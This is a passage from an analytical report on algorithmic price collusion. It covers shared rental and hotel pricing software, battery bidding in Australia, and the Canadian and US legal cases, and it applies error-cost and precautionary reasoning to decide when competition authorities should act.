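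Eschenbaum also ran the test with 500 groups of batteries from other suppliers, each similar in capacity to the group that shared a supplier. None of them explained the missed sales as well as the original group did, so the result isn't just a side effect of every seller losing money when the price falls. A hidden cost, such as wear on the battery, could also make an owner hold back. In most cases that cost would have to be implausibly high, but for Fluence's batteries at shares of 30 to 40%, A$8 per MWh would be enough, which is below Eschenbaum's benchmark of A$11. The evidence for a threshold at 30% is therefore weaker for Fluence than for Tesla.

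The estimated cost to consumers is A$5.5 million a year. Eschenbaum considers this conservative because it assumes that only one owner changes its bids at a time and because the number of batteries is growing fast.

### Canada's inquiry into rental software

In late 2024 Canada's industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, asked the Competition Bureau to investigate whether corporate landlords were using YieldStar to fix rents, according to PYMNTS's *Canada to Investigate Potential Rent Hikes by Corporate Landlords Using AI Software* (2024). The U.S. Department of Justice had sued YieldStar's maker, RealPage, that August. The Bureau opened its inquiry in January 2025 and included a second supplier, Yardi. According to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, the Bureau wanted to know whether tenants were paying more than they would have without the software.

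The Bureau considered two possible breaches of the Competition Act. One was abuse of a dominant position by either supplier, and the other was an agreement that substantially harmed competition. An article on Mondaq, a legal news site, lists the three practices it examined:

- pooling landlords' private data
- special rules in the software that inflated the recommended rents
- penalties for landlords who rejected recommendations

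Officials consulted landlords, property managers, tenants' associations, software suppliers, academics and other competition authorities.

In November 2025 the Competition Bureau (2025) closed its inquiry into RealPage and Yardi because too few landlords used their software for it to harm competition substantially. Use had grown gradually after the products reached Canada, then fell significantly from late 2024, when the public began to take an interest. DLA Piper's *Competition Bureau closes investigation into RealPage and Yardi* (2025) quotes the Bureau as saying that, with "relatively low adoption", it was "unable to demonstrate such substantial harm". The Bureau also could not show that either supplier was dominant.

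The Bureau did not have to prove that rents had already gone up. According to DLA Piper, Canadian law also covers agreements likely to reduce competition substantially, and the Bureau can infer this likelihood from how the software works and how many competitors use it. The case still failed because too few competitors used the software.

The Bureau did not clear the software. It said it remained concerned about the harm such tools could do in rental housing, and it may reopen the inquiry if it receives new information. In published guidance, it also warned against using competitors' private data, making recommendations hard to reject, setting price floors, and telling landlords about their competitors, including whether those competitors use the same software.

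### Why low adoption makes a null result weak

Even pricing software that fully coordinates its users' rents does little harm across a market if few landlords use it. In the ten cities Calder-Wang and Kim studied, 6.5% of buildings used pricing software in 2009, and the estimated effect of full coordination was $13.60 a month per affected flat. In 2019, about 25% of buildings used it, and the estimated effect was $24.90. Averaged over all flats, including those not priced by the software, the effect rises from about 90 cents a month to $6.20, assuming that buildings with and without it are the same size. An official looking for substantial harm might find it in 2019 but not in 2009, although the model assumes that the software coordinates its users' rents in both years.

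The Canadian result should therefore hardly change anyone's view of what the software does when many landlords use it. Suppose someone is 80% sure that it coordinates rents in those conditions. With adoption as low as in Canada, they might expect an inquiry to find too little evidence of coordination 95% of the time if they are right, and always if they are wrong. That finding would lower their confidence from 80% to 79%. If most landlords in a city had used the software, so that an inquiry had only a 40% chance of missing the coordination, the same finding would lower it to 62%.

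The United States offers a better test, because more landlords there use the software. The White House's *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) estimates that landlords use RealPage's software for nearly one in four flats in apartment buildings, though the share varies widely between cities. Adoption in Canada was also low partly because landlords cut back after the software came under suspicion. The inquiry is still good evidence that the software was not substantially harming competition in Canada's rental market, which is what the Bureau had to decide.

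Calder-Wang and Kim report a similar null result. If shared software coordinates rents, rents should have risen most where RealPage's purchase of LRO put the most buildings under one supplier. Calder-Wang and Kim found no significant effect in the year after the purchase. But RealPage was still running the two programs separately, with separate databases, so the purchase had not yet created a larger group of landlords using the same program. The result is compatible with coordination within each program and with no coordination at all.

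Italy's inquiry into air fares to Sicily and Sardinia found that airlines set prices mostly through fixed rules and human control. This suggests that learning programs were not raising those fares, but it is almost no evidence of what such programs would do if airlines let them set prices.

Canada's Competition Bureau may learn more from its investigation of Kalibrate, which gives petrol stations pricing guidance and information about their competitors. The investigation began in July 2024, and the Bureau still listed it as open in May 2026. If many neighbouring stations use Kalibrate and the Bureau finds no effect on prices, that will be much stronger evidence against coordination than the rental inquiry provided.

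None of these Canadian cases involves independent programs that learn to collude. *AI tools aren’t (currently) jacking up rents illegally* (Reevely, 2025) reports that Matthew Boswell, then Canada's competition commissioner, described AI-driven collusion as a gap in the law, because the Competition Act deals with what people do.

### Whether shared software makes autonomous collusion more likely

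The rental and electricity studies do answer two doubts about autonomous collusion, namely that managers would overrule a program that lost them sales and that customers would quickly make high prices unprofitable. In both markets, firms seem to have followed their software even when its prices lost them business, and apparently gained from doing so. Firms using independent programs would have the same incentive to keep prices high, and collusion between those programs would also depend on managers being willing to leave pricing to software.

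But a shared supplier avoids the hardest part of autonomous collusion, settling on a high price by trial and error, because it only has to put both firms' profits into one calculation.

This difference also affects where each kind of collusion can occur. In each of the ten cities Calder-Wang and Kim studied, apartment ownership is at least as dispersed as it would be among 125 landlords of equal size. Simulated Q-learning programs colluded less with three or four sellers than with two, so 125 of them would be unlikely to collude. A software supplier can coordinate any number of landlords, as long as they sign up and follow its advice. Evidence from such a market can't show that independent programs would collude in a concentrated one.

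Both studies also come close to testing directly whether independent programs learned to collude in these markets. If they had, the coordination should have extended across suppliers. From 2009 to 2017, YieldStar and LRO belonged to competing companies and recommended rents in the same cities. Calder-Wang and Kim found no significant coordination between the two groups of users, although they found it within each group using the same method. In Australia, batteries with different suppliers explained the missed sales less well than batteries with the same supplier.

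This is only mild evidence against autonomous collusion. A statistically insignificant result doesn't prove that the two groups competed, and nobody outside the companies knows whether YieldStar or LRO could have learned a reward-punishment strategy. Two markets are also a tiny sample if such collusion is rare.

The more important effect may be on how to interpret the German petrol study. Evidence that shared suppliers coordinate prices elsewhere makes a shared supplier a more plausible reason for the higher margins there, and learning a less plausible one. The person in the earlier example thought that if software had raised the margins, there was a 15% chance that learning was the cause. They put the overall risk of learned reward-punishment strategies at 34%. If they now lower the 15% to 10%, the 34% falls to 31%. They should be more confident that pricing software is raising some real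 prices, and slightly less confident that independent programs have learned to do it.

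## When a competition authority should act without proof of harm

What an official who puts the risk of learned collusion at 31% should do about it depends on how much harm the collusion would do, how much of that harm a measure would prevent, and what the measure would cost if no firm were colluding. Lawyers and economists call this error-cost analysis. In *Taking the Error Out of "Error Cost" Analysis*, Baker (2015) explains that analysts judge a legal rule by the combined costs of condemning harmless conduct, tolerating harmful conduct, and running the legal process.

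These costs include effects on people who never go to court. Baker's example is the rule against parking in front of a fire hydrant. If the penalty were very severe, nobody would park there, so courts would hear no cases and make no mistakes, but a doctor rushing to save a patient would have to drive on. If nobody enforced the rule, courts would also hear no cases, and firefighters would find the hydrants blocked. An absence of cases is therefore compatible with a rule that is much too strict or much too lax.

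### Easterbrook's argument for tolerance

The best-known argument for leaving doubtful conduct alone is in *The Limits of Antitrust* (Easterbrook 1985, first published in 1984). Frank Easterbrook, an American law professor who later became a federal judge, argued that wrongly condemning conduct does more damage than wrongly tolerating it. If a court wrongly tolerates a monopoly, the high prices attract competitors, who bring prices down. If it wrongly condemns a useful practice, the ruling also deters other firms from using it, and no competitor can reverse a ruling. Easterbrook conceded that the market might take a long time to correct itself, and thought the main purpose of antitrust law was to speed up that correction. *The Easterbrook Theorem* (2021) applies the same ranking of errors to digital markets.

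Baker argues that new competitors don't arrive often enough or fast enough for courts to rely on them to bring prices down. In the headphone market, a third shop might notice the other two charging €16 and consider opening at €15, but its decision depends on the price it will get after it opens. If it expects the two existing shops to drop to €13 when it arrives, the €16 they charge today gives it no reason to open, and shops with pricing software could make that cut within minutes.

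Baker also cites a study of 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. The cartels lasted more than eight years on average, and 28% lasted at least ten. Antitrust enforcement ended 80% of them, so many would probably have lasted longer without it. People ran these cartels, and programs might behave differently, but the figures are hard to reconcile with a general claim that markets soon correct high prices on their own.

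Even Robert Bork, whose 1978 book *The Antitrust Paradox* did much to narrow American antitrust law, wanted to keep the ban on price-fixing agreements. He worried less about markets with few sellers and no agreement, which he thought probably did not restrict output much. Baker answers that economic research has since linked concentrated markets to higher prices, with or without a cartel.

Easterbrook's argument is strongest for programs that overcharge by mistake, because a shop that discovers the mistake can earn more by cutting its price. It is weaker for programs that punish undercutting, since neither shop gains from cutting its price first. The argument's strength also depends on how easily the measure can be reversed. A court precedent may bind firms for decades, although Baker disputes that bad precedents generally outlast market power. An authority that orders firms to keep records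 of their programs' prices can cancel the order after two years. Decision theory, which Baker calls a neutral tool, therefore supports caution about some measures and not others.

### How probable the harm has to be

Suppose collusion, if it exists, does harm *H*. A measure would remove a share *s* of that harm, and would cost *K* whether or not anyone is colluding. If the probability of collusion is *p*, the measure's expected benefit is *p* × *s* × *H*. The measure is worth taking when this exceeds *K*, which means when:

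*p* > *K* ÷ (*s* × *H*)

If *H* is 100 and *s* is 0.5, a successful measure saves 50. A measure that costs 5 is then worth taking if the probability of collusion is above 10%, and one that costs 30 is worth taking if the probability is above 60%.

In the earlier calculation about missing cases, a starting probability of 40% fell to 37.5% if existing collusion had a 10% chance of being discovered, and to about 6% if it had a 90% chance. The table shows what an official who holds each probability should expect to gain or lose from the two measures.

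| Measure | Probability needed | Expected result at 37.5% | Expected result at 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs 5 | 10% | gain of 13.75 | loss of 2 |
| Costs 30 | 60% | loss of 11.25 | loss of 27 |

At 37.5%, the cheap measure is worthwhile despite the lack of cases, but the expensive one is not. An official whose estimate is 31% should reach the same decisions. At 6%, neither measure is worthwhile, though one that cost less than 3 would be. Neither "there is no proof" nor "there is a real risk" is therefore enough to settle whether to act, because the decision also depends on the cost of the measure.

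The estimate of harm matters as much as the probability. If *H* is 200, both thresholds halve, to 5% and 30%. The cheap measure is then justified even at a probability of 6%, and the expensive one is justified at 37.5%. Nobody has a good estimate of *H* for autonomous collusion, so two officials who agree on the probability may still disagree about what to do.

Officials may also disagree about whose losses to count. When both headphone shops raise their price from €14 to €16, customers lose €14 a week at each shop. They pay €12 more for the six pairs they still buy and lose €2 of value on the two pairs they no longer buy. But each shop earns €4 more, so society loses only €10 per shop. If the same ratio holds for a harm of 100 to customers, society loses about 71, and an official who counts everyone's losses equally needs a probability of 14% to justify the cheap measure and 84% to justify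 the expensive one.

The formula also assumes that a measure costs the same whether or not firms are colluding, but some measures cost much less when they are. If an order to withdraw a program costs 30 when the program was competing and nothing when it was colluding, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × 30. The threshold then falls from 60% to 37.5%, and the first official in the table would be exactly undecided. An authority can therefore justify acting on weaker evidence if it finds measures that cost competing firms little.

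### Weak and strong precaution

In environmental law, acting before anyone has shown harm is called the precautionary principle. *Precautionary Antitrust* (Portuese, 2022) traces the principle's history through international declarations, which differ considerably in what they require.

The weak form of the precautionary principle holds that uncertainty alone does not justify inaction. In 1987, ministers from North Sea countries accepted that dangerous substances might require controls before absolutely clear scientific evidence had linked them to damage. The strong form requires anyone proposing a risky activity to show that it is safe. A 1982 United Nations charter stated that activities should not go ahead where people do not fully understand their possible harm to nature. The 1998 Wingspread meeting of environmentalists placed the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity instead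 of on the public.

The threshold formula already contains the weak form, since it lets an authority act whenever the probability of harm is high enough to justify the cost of acting. The strong form would set the threshold at zero until the firm proved its innocence. A firm with a learning program could hardly do that, because whether the program keeps prices high depends partly on the programs it competes against, and the firm can't test it against software that its rivals have not yet bought.

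Supporters of the strong form usually defend it by pointing to irreversible damage. Talbot Page, an early advocate of precaution about toxic chemicals, argued that people may die if regulators miss a danger, whereas needless regulation costs money. The legal scholar Frank Cross objected that Page had asserted this difference without proving it.

The argument applies only partly to high prices. Some customers' losses are permanent, because customers of an undiscovered cartel get nothing back, and those who overpaid because of lawful tacit collusion have no claim to a refund even if someone discovers it. But prices can fall soon after the firms change their programs, and the loss builds gradually, without becoming catastrophic at any point. The permanent losses are a reason to count past overcharges in full when estimating *H*, but they don't justify ignoring *K*.

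European courts apply the precautionary principle mainly to health, safety and the environment. Portuese argues that it has also entered competition policy, and gives the EU's Digital Markets Act, a set of rules for large online platforms, as the main example. *Synthetic futures and competition law* considers whether competition authorities may come to apply the principle more generally to technologies such as AI.

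The World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health is a useful model for acting without proof of harm. Under the agreement, a country may restrict imports on incomplete evidence, but it has to use the information available, seek more, and review the restriction within a reasonable time. A competition authority could attach the same conditions to a rule on pricing programs. The rule would expire unless the authority learned something that justified keeping it.

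### What an authority gains by waiting

An authority that waits may learn whether the risk is real before it pays for a measure. Suppose the harm of 100 builds up evenly over ten years, so that a measure delayed by a year can prevent 45 of harm instead of 50. The measure still costs 5 or 30, paid once, and the probability of collusion is 37.5%. The table leaves out the cost of any inquiry.

| Plan | Measure costing 5 | Measure costing 30 |
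|---|---|---|
| Act now | 13.75 | −11.25 |
| Wait a year, learn the truth, act only if the risk is real | 15 | 5.6 |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, then act | 11.9 | −13.1 |
| Never act | 0 | 0 |

Waiting for the inquiry's answer turns the expensive measure from an expected loss into a gain. Waiting adds only 1.25 for the cheap measure, so delaying it is not worthwhile if the inquiry costs more than that. The authority could adopt the cheap measure now and hold the inquiry before deciding on the expensive one.

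Waiting is useful only for what the authority learns in the meantime, and it will learn very little if nobody is looking for collusion. If outside economists have a 2% chance of proving real collusion during the year, waiting for them before taking the expensive measure is worth about 0.1. An official inquiry with a 30% chance of detecting real collusion is worth 1.7, and a perfect one is worth 5.6. An authority that says it is waiting for evidence should therefore be able to say who is collecting it and how likely they are to find it.

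This also changes the case for record-keeping. Records are valuable because they make a later inquiry more accurate, for instance by preserving the version of a program that was setting prices when margins rose. They do not lower prices by themselves. If they removed only 5% of the harm, at a cost of 5, the formula would justify them only at a probability of 100%. An official who judged records only by the harm they directly prevent would therefore reject them, and might then have to decide about a ban with no better information than before.

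An authority also has more reason to wait when a measure is hard to reverse. A firm that has scrapped its software and dismissed the staff who ran it can't easily undo those changes. But waiting can also make a ban more disruptive, because it affects more firms once a whole industry relies on the software.

### The cost of acting too early

Portuese objects to precautionary antitrust mainly because he thinks it discourages innovation. Innovation is risky and expensive, and firms fund it from profits that perfect competition would remove. Following the economist Joseph Schumpeter, he argues that large firms with some market power have been an important source of progress. Officials who act before any harm appears will prefer small, predictable changes, because they understand the effects of new practices least. If firms must also prove that their practices are harmless, the firm with the newest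 idea will find it hardest to do so.

The problem of missing evidence strengthens this objection. Collusion leaves some trace in prices, even if economists struggle to interpret it, but a useful program that nobody built because of a ban leaves none. An authority that acts too early may therefore never discover its mistake. Anyone who gives weight to hidden collusion despite the lack of cases should also give some weight to hidden losses from regulation.

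Firms have good reasons to use pricing programs. Harrington lists four gains: better estimates of demand, prices better suited to current conditions, faster reactions when conditions change, and prices tailored to individual customers. Some of these gains reach customers. Calder-Wang and Kim found that buildings with pricing software charged lower rents during a recession.

A ban on learning programs would give up such gains in every market where the programs compete. Suppose the software lowers the cost of two headphone shops from €10 to €9.40 a pair, perhaps by reducing unsold stock, and that after a ban both shops would compete at the old cost of €10.

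| What the programs do | Price with the software | Price after the ban | Effect on customers, per shop per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compete | €13.60 | €14 | lose €3.28 |
| Collude fully | €15.70 | €14 | gain €12.16 |

The ban helps customers overall only if the programs collude in more than about 21% of the markets it covers. An official could think there is a 31% chance that learned collusion exists somewhere and still believe that it affects far fewer than a fifth of all markets with learning software.

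Portuese's argument from Schumpeter is weaker here. He is writing about digital platforms and dominant firms, which may reinvest their profits in new products. A shop that earns €36 instead of €32 because its program has learned not to undercut rivals has not created anything new that customers value. The loss of efficiency is the better objection. It is a strong reason not to ban learning programs as a class, but a much weaker reason not to require firms to keep records or test their programs, since they can still use the software.

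### Breyer's question about remedies

American courts have mostly concluded that any remedy for tacit collusion between people would do more harm than good. Breyer's objection, that a court cannot sensibly order a firm to ignore its rivals, is strongest in markets with few sellers. If one of three equal sellers doubles its sales by cutting its price, it takes half of each rival's business, so it has to expect a response. If there were a hundred equal sellers, it would take about 1% of each rival's business, and they might not notice.

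*The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, by the economic analyst Meher Sethi, considers the two remedies that remain. The first is for a court to stop firms from publishing their prices, but customers need to see them. When petrol stations on the island of Martha's Vineyard faced a price-fixing claim, they asked whether they were supposed not to post their prices, and the court accepted the argument. The second is for a judge to set the prices, which courts are poorly equipped to do. Either remedy would harm far more markets than it helped. In the formula, *K* is so large that even a high probability of tacit collusion would not justify acting.

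In 1954, the US Supreme Court ruled on a case in which several film distributors had refused to let a suburban cinema show their new releases first. It held that the refusals did not prove a conspiracy, because downtown cinemas drew bigger crowds and each distributor had its own reason to prefer them. A rule that treated matching behaviour as proof of conspiracy would have condemned the distributors for separately making the same sensible decision.

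### Harrington's list of prohibited programs

Harrington accepts this reasoning for people but not for programs, whose strategies experts can inspect or test. He proposes prohibiting pricing programs that sustain high prices through reward and punishment, whatever the firm intended. A court would not have to tell a firm what to charge. The firm could charge €16, as long as its program did not keep the price there by punishing a rival's price cuts.

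He does not claim to know which programs belong on the list, and sets out a research programme to find out:

1. Researchers run many learning programs in simulated markets and record which ones end up with high prices.
2. They look for properties that the high-priced programs have and the competitive ones lack.
3. They run the simulations again with those properties forbidden, and check that high prices become rarer and that competitive prices do not change.

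Harrington measures the quality of a list by a likelihood ratio, the chance that it catches a colluding program divided by the chance that it catches a competing one. Suppose 50 of 1,000 programs collude, and a list catches 80% of the colluding programs and 10% of the others. The ratio is 8, but the list catches 40 colluding programs and 95 competing ones, so 70% of the programs it catches are innocent. Using the list does more good than harm only if leaving a colluding program in use is at least 2.4 times as harmful as wrongly removing a competing one.

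Frequent mistakes also weaken deterrence. Baker notes that more wrongful convictions can make firms less careful, because obeying the law no longer protects them. If a shop expects a program that competes to fail the test about as often as one that colludes, it has little reason to choose the one that competes.

A good list of prohibited properties is possible only if firms can do without the properties that help programs collude. Harrington thinks they can. A program has to learn how customers respond to prices, but it does not need to influence a rival's future prices. Random price experiments help a firm learn about demand and probably make collusion harder. But he calls this only "a first cut" and says that if the same properties help programs both learn about demand and collude, the prohibition will either catch almost nothing or discourage competition.

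In later simulations by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, Q-learning programs usually responded with a low price even when a rival had raised its price, so a low price after a rival's cut is not a reliable sign of punishment. A test for punishment would also miss programs that overcharge because they misjudge demand. If much of the harm from independent programs comes from such mistakes, an authority that expected a ban on punishment to remove half of that harm would have to lower its estimate.

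Harrington wrote his article before most of the simulations and field studies, and acknowledged that he had no evidence of algorithmic collusion in a real market. He still thought it prudent to prepare a legal response, because information technology had repeatedly changed faster than experts predicted. His research programme is much easier to defend on those grounds than an immediate prohibition. The research would be inexpensive and would help to show how serious the drawbacks of a prohibition would be, without penalising any firm.

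### Sethi's argument that the law already applies

Sethi goes further and argues that American courts don't need a new prohibition. On this view, tacit collusion is a form of joint conduct, and courts tolerate it only because banning it would do more harm than good. Once a court can identify and remove the means of collusion without hurting competition, that reason no longer applies, and the conduct becomes an unlawful "tacit agreement".

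Sethi relies partly on older cases in which firms coordinated without exchanging promises. In the 1970s, the host of a private dinner for estate agents in Washington, D.C. announced a plan to raise commission from 6% to 7% and said the others could do as they liked. Several followed, and a court treated this as an unlawful agreement. In the early 1990s, American airlines used codes in a shared fare database to signal planned increases. A settlement stopped them from using the codes this way but left them free to publish fares that passengers could buy. In both cases, the firms could have served their customers without the signal.

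Sethi suggests a different test for each kind of program. Experts would read the code of programs that follow fixed rules, and run learning programs in a simulated market to see whether the programs reward high prices and punish low ones. For shared software, a court would use Harrington's later test, which checks whether users' prices rise as more firms adopt the program.

Maureen Ohlhausen, then acting chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, raised the best-known objection in a 2017 speech. She suggested replacing the word "algorithm" with "a guy named Bob". If Bob may lawfully watch a rival's prices and respond to them, it is hard to see why a program may not. Critics similarly argue that no court would ban binoculars because two petrol station owners used them to watch each other's signs. The legal scholar Michal Gal has also argued that if a program merely imitates lawful human conduct,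 the law should not treat it more harshly than a person.

Sethi replies that binoculars only gather information, while a program contains the rule for using it, and a court can remove a collusive rule and leave the rest. This is a good answer if courts can tell which rules are collusive, but Sethi's own example shows how difficult that is. Sethi treats a rule that always charges 99.8% of a rival's price as plainly anticompetitive. In the headphone market, a shop that always charges 50 cents less than its rival can push both prices up if the rival knows the rule and plans around it. But if the rival ignores the rule and keeps charging €14, the same code sets the shop's price at €13.50 and customers benefit.

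The proposed remedies for learning programs have similar problems. Sethi would stop them from using rivals' past prices, but would let them respond to current or recent ones. The Q-learning programs of Calvano and colleagues kept prices high using only the previous period's prices. A stricter rule could backfire, because in simulations by Baek and colleagues, programs that left rivals' prices out of their estimates of demand ended up overcharging. Sethi's alternative is to build a penalty for collusive strategies into the program's objective, which requires a reliable way of recognising those strategies.

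The test for shared software is more practical because it needs only prices, adoption dates and data on other influences such as costs. Sethi maintains that prices will rise with adoption only if the supplier is coordinating its customers. Economic Policy's *Protecting consumers from AI-powered collusion*, a summary of Harrington's research, more cautiously suggests using the result together with other evidence. That seems wise, since a program that misjudged demand for all its users could also raise prices as it spread.

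Sethi states that prohibiting these programs "generates no error costs", citing Harrington's claim that the useful and collusive properties of programs are separate. But Sethi leaves out Harrington's warning that this was a first approximation. If prohibition did no harm to competing firms, almost any probability of collusion would justify acting. Nobody knows how much harm it would do, because no authority is known to have tested competing firms' commercial programs for collusive properties. An authority could start by testing programs from markets it believes are competitive and counting how many fail.

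## What authorities, legislatures and courts have done

Competition authorities have written about learned collusion for nearly a decade, but almost all of the legal action so far concerns agreements between people, software that rivals share, or private data that rivals pool. Part of the reason is that an authority can publish a study based on a theory, and a legislature can pass a law without proving anything, but a customer who sues under American cartel law has to set out facts that suggest an agreement.

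### Studies and consultations

The OECD held its first meeting on algorithms and collusion in 2017, when it was particularly concerned about self-learning programs. In a 2023 note, the OECD's secretariat reported that academics still disagreed about how great a threat these programs posed, and advised authorities to find out which markets use pricing software from a common supplier. The secretariat added that most enforcement cases about algorithms had concerned self-preferencing, in which a platform favours its own products. Investigators therefore had more practice examining one firm's program than examining how two programs interact.

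The OECD secretariat's 2025 note on the G7 countries describes studies and consultations as the most common response. The secretariat found only a few cases, mainly about familiar conduct such as price fixing and information exchange, and thought it too early to predict whether many more would follow.

The response of the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) was typical. In a 2018 working paper, it described how programs might learn to collude tacitly, but thought that competitors using the same algorithm supplier posed the most immediate risk, and it recommended more research. Its broader 2021 study listed ways to examine an algorithm. Officials could read the code or run the program on test data if they had access, and otherwise could collect prices automatically or recruit consumers as digital mystery shoppers. The CMA also recommended guidance for businesses and continuing checks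 on algorithms.

In a joint report in 2019, the French and German authorities questioned whether programs were likely to learn to collude. They pointed out that programs need time to learn and may lose money while they do, that markets keep changing, and that firms and their programs differ. Later simulations supported some of these doubts. The authorities concluded that EU cartel law at the time allowed them to address the possible concerns. That conclusion is easier to accept for shared software than for independent programs, because EU law lets firms adapt to each other's prices as long as each decides alone.

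In June 2025, Japan's Fair Trade Commission published outside opinions it had collected on the subject. Respondents thought parallel behaviour by pricing programs was "somewhat unrealistic", because companies analyse data differently and each program learns from its own firm's records. They may be right, but their opinion is weak evidence, because a firm whose program had learned to punish undercutting would probably not know it.

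Canada's consultation also could not establish how many pricing programs are colluding. The Competition Bureau (2026) received more than 100 submissions between June and August 2025 and summarised them the following January. Respondents said that algorithmic pricing makes markets more efficient, that it can lead to anticompetitive behaviour, and that a lack of transparency about data could do harm. They wanted regulation that would not stifle innovation. The Bureau said the consultation would help it respond quickly, and announced no new rule. An authority can learn from submissions like these what people fear and which measures firms would find expensive.

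Several authorities have also hired people who could find out whether algorithmic collusion occurs in real markets. The CMA set up a data unit in 2019, and France, Canada, the EU and the US Federal Trade Commission had created similar teams by 2023. However, most of the published studies reviewed research and opinions, so they could not have detected learned collusion even if it were common.

### Acting on signs of harm in Germany and Britain

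In 2018 Germany's Monopolies Commission, an independent body that advises the federal government, recommended closer monitoring through sector inquiries, in which the competition authority examines a whole industry without accusing any firm. It said lawmakers should consider shifting some of the burden of proof to firms if concrete signs emerged that pricing algorithms were encouraging collusion and existing law proved hard to enforce.

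The proposal leaves open how strong the signs would have to be. The higher margins in the German petrol study, which first appeared in draft two years later, might well be strong enough.

Shifting the burden of proof to firms would help show whether neighbouring stations had bought the same program, since a station can easily produce an invoice. But a station would need to know how its rival's program worked to prove that its own had never learned to collude. A narrower version would require firms to prove only facts within their control, such as who supplied the program and which data it used.

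In 2023 German lawmakers gave their competition authority the power to order remedies after a sector inquiry if it finds a significant and continuing disruption of competition, even if no firm has broken the law. Parallel behaviour by competitors can count as such a disruption, so the power could in principle apply to independent pricing programs that keep prices high.

Britain has had a similar power for longer. In 2014 its Competition Commission concluded that the largest cement producers were coordinating, and ordered one of them, Lafarge Tarmac, to sell a plant, without needing to find that the producers had an agreement. Neither country's authority is known to have used these powers against pricing algorithms, but the powers allow an authority to act against some tacit collusion if it can prove the effect on a market.

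### The RealPage lawsuits and settlements

The US Department of Justice and several states sued RealPage in August 2024 and added several large property managers as defendants in January 2025. They alleged agreements to share data and align rents, and also that RealPage had unlawfully monopolised the market for rent-setting software. None of these claims requires proof that a program learned to collude.

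The department has since settled with several defendants. Cortland, a property manager, agreed in its proposed settlement not to train or run any pricing model on competitors' sensitive data. It may use another company's pricing software only under the supervision of a court-appointed monitor. In November 2025 the department proposed a settlement with RealPage. RealPage's software would not be allowed to use competitors' private data when it recommends a rent, and could train on such data only once they are at least 12 months old.

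The litigation was still going on in late 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026), the department had reached a proposed settlement with another large landlord, and a federal court had allowed a group of state attorneys general to pursue their own claims against RealPage and three landlords.

These settlements resemble precautionary action because they restrict software that no court has found harmful. The defendants consented to them, however, perhaps to avoid the cost and risk of a trial. The restrictions are also fairly light, since a landlord can keep using software to set rents as long as it doesn't depend on rivals' confidential information.

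For the same reason, the settlements would do little about independent learning programs. If the headphone shops accepted similar terms, shop A's program could still use its own sales records and the price on shop B's website. The Q-learning programs of Calvano and colleagues kept prices high with only that information.

The department's advice to other companies also focuses on data. In September 2026 Daniel Glad, a senior official in its antitrust division, told companies to know what data go into their pricing tools, where the results go, and whether the tools pool competitors' private information. He also encouraged firms and employees to report problems early, and noted that engineers, salespeople and executives may each know part of what happened. Such reports could help the department discover shared pools of data, but they are less likely to uncover a strategy that a program learned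 without anyone noticing.

### Two appeals courts and the same software

Two American appeals courts have ruled on cases about hotels that used pricing software from the same supplier, Cendyn. The Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, ruled against hotel guests from Las Vegas in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (Bea, 2025). The Third Circuit, which includes New Jersey, ruled in favour of guests from Atlantic City in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026).

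Both courts had to decide whether the case could go ahead. At that stage, judges assume the plaintiffs' factual claims are true and ask whether they would plausibly be a violation. Neither court decided whether the software had raised prices.

| | Las Vegas | Atlantic City |
|---|---|---|
| Claim on appeal | The hotels' separate licences with Cendyn together raised prices | The hotels agreed with each other, through Cendyn, to fix prices |
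| Hotels' private data | Each hotel supplied its own, with no claim that Cendyn pooled them | Cendyn allegedly used all the hotels' data to advise each one |
| Recommendations accepted | 90%, according to Cendyn's marketing | 90%, according to the complaint |
| When the hotels adopted the software | 2004 to about 2014 | 2004 to 2018 |
| Result | Dismissed in August 2025 | Reinstated in July 2026 |

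The Las Vegas plaintiffs had also alleged an agreement among the hotels, but they dropped that claim on appeal. Their remaining argument was that a court should examine the licences because several competitors had signed them and prices had then gone up. The court refused, comparing Cendyn to a market research firm that tells several hotels what their guests want. The hotels may all charge more as a result, but each still gains by taking customers from the others.

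That comparison works if the software advises each hotel on what is best for that hotel alone. It fails if the supplier gives weight to the other hotels' profits, as Calder-Wang and Kim's results suggest rental software did. Bea, who wrote the opinion, partly allowed for this in a footnote, where he wrote that the analysis might change if Cendyn had shared each hotel's confidential information. The court also left open whether a hotel may let a supplier set its prices outright.

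In the Atlantic City case, a lower court had dismissed the complaint partly because it did not claim that Cendyn pooled the hotels' data. The Third Circuit found that claim in several places in the same complaint. According to the plaintiffs, each hotel knew that its rivals were also supplying live data on prices and occupancy and following Cendyn's recommendations. Staff needed special permission to override a price, and Cendyn scored hotels on how often they did so.

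A casino hotel with empty rooms has a strong reason to cut its rates, because guests also gamble, and the court gave this a lot of weight. Yet the Atlantic City hotels allegedly rented 5% fewer rooms in 2022 than in 2019 and charged 25% more for them. The judges wrote that they could "think of no other explanation" than collusion for the hotels' willingness to keep rates up.

There are other explanations, though a trial would have to test them. American consumer prices rose by about 14% between 2019 and 2022, so the real increase in room rates was closer to 9%. The court cites official figures showing that rooms' share of Atlantic City casino revenue rose from about 11% in 2017 to 19% in 2019, while gambling's share fell from 72% to 55%. Rooms may have become a more important business, although higher rates would also have increased their share. The software might also have misjudged demand,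 as it did in the simulations by Baek and colleagues.

Lawyers disagree about how far the two rulings conflict. Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026), in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels*, say the rulings arguably split the circuits. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) sees an emerging consensus that a claim of agreement can survive only if the plaintiffs allege pooled confidential data. Holland & Knight's reading fits the two opinions better, because the Ninth Circuit never ruled on a claim like the one the Third Circuit accepted. The US Supreme Court left the question open when it declined to review the Las Vegas case in April 2026.

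The rulings do agree that competitors don't break cartel law merely by watching each other and charging similar prices. In the Third Circuit, plaintiffs also need "plus factors", such as a motive to conspire or signs that the firms exchanged information. The court noted that a motive may show only that the market has few sellers. A plaintiff would have very little such evidence to add against two firms whose separate programs had learned to punish undercutting.

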